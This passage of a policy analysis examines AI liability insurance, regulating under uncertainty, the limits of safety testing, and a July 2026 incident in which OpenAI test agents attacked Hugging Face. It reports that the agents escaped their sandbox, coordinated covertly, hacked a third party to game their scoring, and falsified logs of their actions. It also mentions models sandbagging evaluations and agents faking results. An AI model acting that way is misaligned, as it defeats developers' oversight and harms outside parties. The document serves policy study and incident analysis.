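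But hardly anyone would sell this insurance. Trout thinks, based on conversations with insurers, that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the policy limit, and that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost Larkspur $120 million to $200 million a year, up to a tenth of its revenue. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they don't, to force insurance companies to cover them through a joint pool.

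A mutual insurer owned by five AI developers would know more about AI than an ordinary insurer, since its members could lend it engineers. But the members would all want low premiums and easy conditions. They also use similar methods, so one flaw might cause losses at several of them in the same year.

Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or persuade its investors to put up the money instead, couldn't deploy the model, so insurers and investors would in effect decide which models reached the public. Trout would consider it a failure if a lack of insurance stopped AI development, whereas Weil thinks that would sometimes be the right result.

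### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined compulsory insurance with a limit on liability, because power companies wouldn't build reactors without affordable cover. Under the current version, the plant operator's private insurance pays first. If the damage exceeds that, all the country's reactor operators contribute to a second layer of cover after the accident. Their liability ends when this layer runs out, and Congress would then have to decide what else to do for the victims.

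Suppose a similar law covered ten AI developers, each with a $2 billion policy and a duty to contribute up to $3 billion after an accident by any of them. Victims could collect up to $32 billion. After a moderate disaster, that money would arrive quickly and fairly reliably, but it would cover only about 3% of a $1 trillion loss. The law would also give the $50 billion company much less financial reason to prevent an accident. The company and its insurer would pay at most $5 billion, so halving its 0.1% risk would save them $2.5 million on average instead of $25 million.

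This is essentially why Weil rejects the model. A cap on liability makes sense if the purpose is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. Nuclear regulators could make up for the weaker incentive with safety rules, but Weil thinks nobody can yet write such rules for AI. Trout replies that a high enough cap would do little harm, because beyond some point larger damages probably don't change what companies do. That is right for a cap above what the company could pay, but not for the cap in this example.

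The Oxford Law Blogs post proposes keeping the shared payments but removing the cap. Frontier developers would be jointly liable for whatever the responsible company couldn't pay. If the ten developers were each worth $50 billion, they would together have $500 billion at stake. Halving the 0.1% risk would reduce their expected losses by $250 million, so as a group they would want the $200 million precaution. They would also have a reason to watch one another. However, each would have to let its rivals see enough of its work to judge the risk, and a careful company could go bankrupt because of another's carelessness.

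Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers against the largest disasters and charge each a fee based on its risk. If the $50 billion company paid for the whole expected loss, its fee would be $1 billion, and halving the risk would save it $500 million. It would then take the precaution without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit. Like a tax on risk, the fee would require the estimate that Weil thinks officials lack. Trout would get it by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The reward would have to be large, because a developer that talked the estimate down from 0.1% to 0.01% would cut its fee by $900 million. Halving the risk would then save the company only $50 million, so it would again refuse the precaution.

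## Should governments act before the evidence is in?

Deciding whether to regulate now or wait requires an estimate of the chance of disaster, as does setting a fee based on risk. AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their dangers arrives slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt a mistaken rule that is hard to remove, but if they wait, irreversible harm may happen first.

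Many of this year's frontier models seem to fall below the American compute threshold, which is a mild example of an early rule that is hard to correct. The internet shows the danger of waiting. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 1976 article that warned how hard it was to secure most computer systems and suggested remedies. In 1988 a graduate student who wanted to count the machines on the internet released a program that compromised 5 to 10% of them within a day. He was convicted, but the underlying weaknesses remained, and the network's early design became harder to change as more people depended on it.

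### What is it worth to find out first?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that frontier models are dangerous. If they are, each year without regulation carries a 5% chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $50 billion a year. If they aren't, there is no risk. A rule would halve the chance of disaster and cost $10 billion a year, mostly by delaying useful models.

The rule costs $10 billion a year and saves $25 billion a year if the models are dangerous. Officials think there is only a 10% chance that they are, so the expected saving is $2.5 billion and the rule isn't worth its cost. If they put the chance at 50%, the expected saving would be $12.5 billion and the rule would be worth having. It breaks even at a 40% chance.

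Now suppose a disclosure law would reveal whether the models are dangerous. Officials would adopt the rule only if the models were dangerous, for a net gain of $15 billion a year. There is a 10% chance that they are, so the disclosure law is worth $1.5 billion a year, even though adopting the rule right away would lose money.

| Chance that models are dangerous | Yearly net gain from adopting the rule now | Yearly value of learning the truth first |
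|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$7.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 40% | 0 | $6 billion |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 90% | $12.5 billion | $1 billion |

Better evidence is most useful near the break-even point, where adopting a rule and not adopting it look about equally good. If a rule is 90% likely to be justified, officials would adopt it anyway and would usually be right, so better evidence would rarely change their decision.

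### When waiting goes wrong

This calculation assumes that officials can change the rule every year. Suppose instead that a rule adopted now will stay in force for ten years, whatever the evidence shows. Suppose also that officials put the chance of danger at 50% and that the evidence will settle the matter in a year. Adopting the rule now gains $25 billion over the decade. Waiting a year, and then adopting it only if the models are dangerous, gains $67.5 billion. If officials could repeal the rule, they would do best to adopt it at once and drop it if the models proved safe, which would gain $70 billion. A clause that ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it therefore makes early action much easier to defend.

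The evidence may also come only when a disaster happens. Officials can learn only a little from years without one. If they start with a 10% estimate that the models are dangerous, and dangerous models would have a 40% chance of causing a disaster in ten years without a rule, then ten such years with no disaster should lower their estimate only to about 6%.

A rule slows this learning further, because a year without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety when the rule may have prevented one. Officials who start at 50% need eight such years to fall below the break-even point without the rule, and about 16 with it. They could learn much faster from near misses, but California's law exempts many of them from reporting.

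Good evidence helps only if someone can act on it. If the government takes two years to turn proof of danger into a working rule, there is almost a 10% chance of disaster in the meantime. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build the capacity to govern AI now, whether or not they expect to need strict rules. Their argument assumes that transformative AI is possible. Hiring experts, one way to build that capacity, is much easier to reverse than a licensing system, so the proposal avoids most of the dilemma of whether to act before the evidence is in.

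The answer depends heavily on the probabilities, which are in dispute, and on the size of the disaster. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, the break-even point falls from 40% to 4%. If dangerous models have a 1% yearly chance of causing the original $1 trillion disaster, instead of 5%, the rule saves at most $5 billion a year and is never worth $10 billion. Careful people could choose different numbers from these ranges and reach opposite conclusions.

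Some lawyers would rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious or irreversible threat. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the existential threat from AI could, in theory, require precautionary regulation under international law. But lawyers must still decide whether the principle requires states to act or only permits them to, and how much the costs should count. Slowing AI development can also do irreversible harm, for example to patients who die before AI helps to find a treatment.

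### What the economic models find

Economists have studied the same choice with more realistic assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that raises growth but may prove disastrous. Each industry chooses between the old technology and the new one. After a disaster, some industries can't switch back, and the damage is larger the more powerful the technology has become. If *μ* is the believed probability that a disaster will ever come, and *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, then during quiet times

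d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

The example starts with a 20% chance (*μ*) that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, its arrival rate (*λ*) is 0.05 a year, so it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8%. The example also assumes that half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop using it after a disaster, and that the damage in each industry would be one to five times that industry's output.

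With these numbers, adoption should start slowly and speed up later. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%. Faster growth makes a disaster more damaging and a short delay less important relative to the enormous benefits that come later.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Taxes that differed by industry could correct this, but officials would need to know a great deal about each industry. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks lower. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this policy is better than no regulation.

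This result supports restrictions on uses more than rules for developers, because the model covers industries that adopt a technology, not companies that train it. The model also assumes that society learns equally fast however widely people use the technology. Finally, it counts each safe year as evidence that the same danger is less likely, but ten safe years with weak AI systems would be poor evidence about a much stronger one.

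If people learn about a technology mainly by using it, restricting it also delays the evidence. The economist Joshua Gans finds that tools that apply after harm occurs, especially liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. That is a good argument for governments to hold off on restrictions only when the company could pay for the harm.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning both by using the technology and by waiting, and recommends a cap on how far the technology can advance by each date. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology, and moves it as evidence arrives. The developer may know more and can always go slower. Because the developer cares less about the harm than the public does, or gains more from success, any news bad enough to make it slow down would also have led the regulator to slow down.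 Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case result, whatever the developer knows, and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later.

Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) shows that without a hard limit the worst-case result can be extremely bad, because a slightly overoptimistic developer may never stop. These are strong arguments for a limit that officials can adjust, and a compute threshold fixed in a statute is a poor substitute. OpenAI's proposal to raise a capability limit in stages is closer. But the proof starts from the regulator's own beliefs, so a bad estimate will lead to a bad limit. It also assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has advanced.

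Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of roughly 1% and to delay AI by no more than a year. The example runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Without new safety research, the risk by the end of that period would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If a lab put all its computing into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. Development at full speed would take 18 months and the regulator can add 12 months of delay, which leaves 30 months for the research. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

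One plan that comes close to that minimum is for the lab to work only on safety at first and then follow its original development schedule. The lab's computing power quadruples in a year, so if it starts a year late, it needs only an eighth of that power, instead of half, to keep up the planned pace of research, and the rest can go to safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

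The 75% figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan's calculation is still useful because it shows what a regulator would have to know before making both promises.

Uncertainty can also affect who should regulate. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares direct government regulation with the competing private regulators that Hadfield and Clark proposed, and finds that under uncertainty private regulators are much better at reducing risk without regulating too much. This result depends on the government giving them a reason to pay for good tests.

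In climate economics, the possibility of irreversible harm usually favors early action. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a textbook, explains that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping points favor acting early. Most studies that use realistic numbers support introducing a carbon tax soon. AI looks more like the second case, since the technology is moving faster than the evidence, but the data on climate risk are much better than the data on AI risk.

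### Could today's tests support a binding standard?

Disclosure is worth the full $1.5 billion only if it reveals whether the models are dangerous. Suppose it instead produces a test that always detects danger but raises a false alarm 10% of the time when the models are safe. Officials would adopt the rule needlessly after each false alarm, and the information would be worth only $0.6 billion. If the test also missed half of the dangerous cases, the chance of danger after an alarm would be about 36%. That is below the break-even point, so officials should ignore the test, and it would be worth nothing.

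Nobody knows the real error rates of frontier safety tests. In other safety-critical industries, engineers often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability target. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that computer scientists can't yet give comparable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behavior. There is also no established way to check a developer's decision that a model's risk is acceptable.

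AI models often perform differently in use than in tests. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. Models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in experiments some have deliberately done badly on tests.

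The report covers evidence published before December 2025, and newer findings are no more reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models before release and tracks how easily people can catch an AI agent doing something it shouldn't. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2, 2026) that many of the properties that make such detection possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A standard that relied on today's monitoring methods could therefore become less effective even if its text stayed the same.

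Testing can be dangerous too. In August AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designed the tests. By October 1 it was ready to resume most of the paused tests. A law requiring every developer to run such tests would also need containment rules.

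AISI itself is not asking for compulsory standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it wants to help developers establish best practices that might later inform formal standards. AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

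These problems are a strong objection to numerical safety standards, such as a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, but a much weaker one to compulsory precautions. Officials can check whether Larkspur, the imaginary developer, secured its model weights, kept its logs and ran the required tests, even if nobody can calculate how much safer these precautions made the model.

A standard can also specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A law could require all developers to do the same. Officials would still be acting on weak evidence, but a developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would have a reason to produce better evidence. This requirement is sensible if the safeguards impose little burden, like a filter on a narrow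 set of questions, but it is harder to justify if the developer has to withhold a useful model until it can prove that no danger exists.

### What earlier regulators knew

Supporters of advance approval often cite drug regulation. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The rule followed a disaster that was small by the standards of the frontier statutes, and it then helped to prevent a larger one. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an American official, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries.

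Kelsey's decision is a good example of acting before the evidence on a particular product is in, but she had a testing method to rely on. Testing AI is harder because some models can detect when they are being tested and may act differently, which a drug can't do. Approval rules can also discourage new products. After Congress tightened the drug rules in 1962, companies introduced far fewer new drugs, though economists still argue about how much of the decline the law caused.

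Aviation is a weaker precedent for acting early. Congress began requiring federal licenses for pilots and certificates for aircraft in 1926, more than 20 years after the first powered flight and after many fatal crashes. Flying has since become extremely safe, thanks to better engineering as well as better rules. Investigators could study the wreckage of each crash, and a crash rarely killed many people beyond those on board. AI regulators could learn the same way from small incidents, but a pandemic started with AI's help could kill too many people for them to wait for one before acting.

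Congress set up licensing for private nuclear reactors in 1954, three years before the first large American nuclear power station opened. No commercial reactor had yet had an accident, but scientists understood radiation well, and everyone knew what the bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bommasani and colleagues similarly say that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the damage.

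Both sides can cite the record of American nuclear regulation. Radiation from an accident at an American commercial reactor is not known to have killed any member of the public. But utilities ordered hardly any new reactors for decades after the late 1970s, and the coal they burned instead polluted the air and shortened many lives. Strict rules contributed to the drop in orders, as did high interest rates and slower growth in demand for electricity. An early rule on AI can likewise do great harm that is hard to see, because nobody can identify the people a missing technology would have helped.

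The evidence against smoking was already strong by the time Congress acted, so tobacco is a poor example of acting before the evidence is in. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and manufacturers' own research confirmed the danger while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild warning on each pack, and weak federal regulation displaced stronger efforts by the states. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to a settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

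Bommasani and colleagues avoid suggesting that AI companies have the same motives, and several of those companies publish unflattering findings about their own models. The comparison still supports requiring AI companies to disclose internal research and protecting employees who reveal it. It is also a reason for Congress to be wary of replacing strong state laws with a weak federal one.

The oil industry is a closer match, because its scientists predicted a harm that hadn't yet happened. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels, and researchers at ExxonMobil later projected global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy. Officials could reasonably have acted on such forecasts decades before most of the damage. But those forecasts came from well-tested physics, and nobody has a comparable theory for predicting how likely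 an AI model is to cause a catastrophe.

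## How each tool responded to the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a rare chance to compare the tools on a real event. Nobody was hurt, but OpenAI lost control of its agents during a test, and they attacked a company that had no part in it.

### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally make them refuse. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR's report on the incident, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them began communicating with one another and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the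 test was scored. The model that did most of this was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

The known damage was small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

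| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents |
| July 8 | Agents in a new round of tests start using a shared message board |
| July 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without naming a culprit |
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models were responsible |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
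| September 18 | Governor Newsom issues order N-9-26 |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |

The June alert was a missed opportunity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the test didn't need to stop.

### Did S.B. 53 require a report?

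Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the break-in fell below the law's threshold, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Because nobody was hurt and the damage was small, the break-in could count only as a case of a model deceiving its own developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through each condition for such a case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

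They wrote in July, before outsiders knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents had tried to. The agents researched ways to alter the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. The condition about deception therefore looks easier to meet than it did when Snow testified, 16 days before the METR report came out.

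KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That description seems too broad, because the law excludes deception in a test that the developer designed to provoke it, and OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking.

The remaining condition is that the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because the break-in injured nobody and cost little, which falls far short of mass casualties. Arguably, though, hundreds of agents working together to defeat their developer's controls is just the sort of warning the legislature had in mind. The larger problem is that a developer must settle such questions before it knows whether to report, and it may need an investigation to settle them.

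The public heard about the break-in anyway, probably sooner than S.B. 53 would have required. Even if a 15-day deadline had run from the first day of the attack, it would have fallen on July 26, five days after OpenAI's announcement. The report could have contained little more than a date and a short summary, and the text reproduced by Counsel Stack exempts such reports from the state's public records law. OpenAI told reporters that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

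A law that covered near misses might have been more useful in June. If the June 27 alert had started a 15-day deadline, the report would have been due on July 12, the day after the attack began. Under the 72-hour deadline that New York will impose from January, officials would have had a report by June 30. But S.B. 53 gives them no power to halt a test, and OpenAI's own staff, who knew much more than any official would have, chose to let the test continue.

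### OpenAI's promises and the outside investigation

OpenAI's safety framework put few limits on testing inside the company. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "high" capabilities, but during development only for a model that reaches the "critical" level. OpenAI could run a prototype below that level with its filters off, without obviously breaking the framework, if it didn't plan to release the model. The voluntary federal review of models before release has a similar gap.

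The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments.

Voluntary practice worked much better after the attack than before it. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, and METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, to check its understanding of what the agents had done (OpenAI, 2026). METR's investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice so it could answer questions and give them fuller records. They ended up spending six days there, with access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files.

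That access changed the account of the agents' motives. Hugging Face had concluded that they wanted to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, but believed that the scoring system would disqualify them if it saw how they had done so. In fact, OpenAI had never set up that check. Better protection for the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

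But OpenAI decided what the investigators could study. Their remit covered June 26 to July 13 and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free credits for running AI models. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but say the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

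So the report is good evidence about the agents but much poorer evidence about the people supervising them. A regulator would have wanted to know why staff let the tests continue in June and who made that decision. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 cases at major developers in which agents defied their users, escaped a test or faked results.

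OpenAI's framework did affect a later model. Fortune (2026) reports that in August the company said its unreleased model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. A promise can restrain work inside a company if it applies before release and the company is willing to say that a model has reached the threshold.

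### Could anyone watching the chips have noticed?

No compute rule in force in July was likely to reveal the attack. Export controls target foreign buyers, and OpenAI is an American company. Location checks on its chips would have shown that they were where they were supposed to be.

Under a duty to report large training runs, officials might have learned about the prototype, which OpenAI describes as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But the agents broke out while OpenAI was testing finished models, and testing takes far less computing than training. If 20,000 agents each generated 10 million tokens with a model of 670 billion parameters, they would use about 2.7 × 10^23 operations, assuming two operations per parameter for each token. That is less than 0.3% of California's threshold for a frontier model.

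A cloud company could have seen that the machines were busy, but they would also have been busy during a successful test. To notice the attack, someone had to monitor what the agents were doing, and OpenAI already had that kind of monitoring but didn't act on it. Compute oversight could still help indirectly if a government made access to chips depend on safe testing, as Belfield proposes, but the benefit would then come from the testing standard.

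### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, sent OpenAI a subpoena on September 30, and on November 16 sued the company and the foundation that controls it. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not S.B. 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so a breach of S.B. 53 could in principle support a claim under it.

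To win the nuisance claim, the state must show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Unlike a plaintiff in a negligence suit, it doesn't have to wait for a death or a ruined building. OpenAI can reply that its agents harmed one company, which has repaired the damage. Bonta argues that every computer connected to the internet is at risk, and that this was far from the only case. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua.

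The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. The June alert will probably be important evidence for this.

The deception claim may be easier to win. The state generally needs to show only that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead the public, and it can compare the company's promises with its internal records. OpenAI will probably argue that its assurances were general, or that they covered the products it sells and not its experiments. Vague promises are often hard to enforce, though a judge may be less tolerant of them in a consumer protection case.

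Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if the judge counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. Profits will be hard to calculate because nobody paid to use the prototype.

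The court orders could therefore matter more than the money. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. If the judge specified how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its agents, the order would amount to a binding safety standard for one company. OpenAI's rivals could keep testing as before, though their lawyers would take note of the order.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards. His objection to who has been sued is fair, but other companies' failures would not make OpenAI's statements accurate. Pusateri also says OpenAI has worked constructively with Bonta's office, while the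 state says the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted summaries.

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have sued. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, Common Dreams reports. A lawsuit might have gained Hugging Face little, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial losses such as the cost of an investigation. Federal hacking law generally requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its AI agents to break in. Hugging Face's claim was therefore uncertain, even though everyone knew whose agents they were.

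A separate lawsuit would reach more of the industry. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated November 12, four nonprofits ask for court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite the July attack and later incidents, including an intrusion into an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits must show that they lost money or property, because the Unfair Competition Law requires this of private plaintiffs, though not of Bonta.

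### The political response

The break-in made some past opponents of regulation more favorable to it. OpenAI had opposed S.B. 1047, but by late August it was asking California to strengthen S.B. 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On September 4, state legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to agree to a safety pact, KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. The legislators included Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills.

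Wiener believes that S.B. 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill probably would have helped with reporting, since it gave developers 72 hours to disclose unrequested model behavior that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Its yearly audits might also have found weak monitoring before July. Its best-known requirement, that developers be able to shut a model down, would have helped less, because OpenAI could have ended the tests in June and chose not to, and the attack was over by the time it understood what had happened in July. An emergency order from the state would also have come too late.

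Newsom issued order N-9-26 on September 18, ten weeks after the attack began. The order convened experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the proposal for regulatory markets, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. It also directed agencies to speed up work on S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405, the new laws on outside verifiers and auditors, and raised the question of how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California. The order imposed no new safety duties on developers, and most of the resulting November recommendations need legislation.

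### What one contained incident can't test

The break-in is much better evidence about detection and response than about prevention. It is by definition a case where prevention failed, but if S.B. 53 or the fear of a lawsuit led another developer to cancel a dangerous test last spring, nobody outside that company would know.

The count of more than 80 incidents doesn't solve this problem without a count of the tests. If OpenAI ran 1,000 comparable tests, it lost control in about 8% of them, but if it ran 100,000, the rate was below 0.1%. California could ask OpenAI and other developers for both numbers to see whether the rate falls after a rule changes.

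The attack was also unusually easy to trace. The agents left thousands of messages on OpenAI's systems, and the victim was a technology company that could recognize an intrusion and discuss it with OpenAI. A small hospital might not have noticed the intrusion. A terrorist using a downloaded model would leave the developer no records and would have strong reason to keep quiet. The incident also did not test whether liability can deter a disaster that no company could pay for, because OpenAI could easily afford the damage to Hugging Face.

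Researchers think stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). California had no binding containment standard in July, so the break-in provides no evidence of how much one would have helped.
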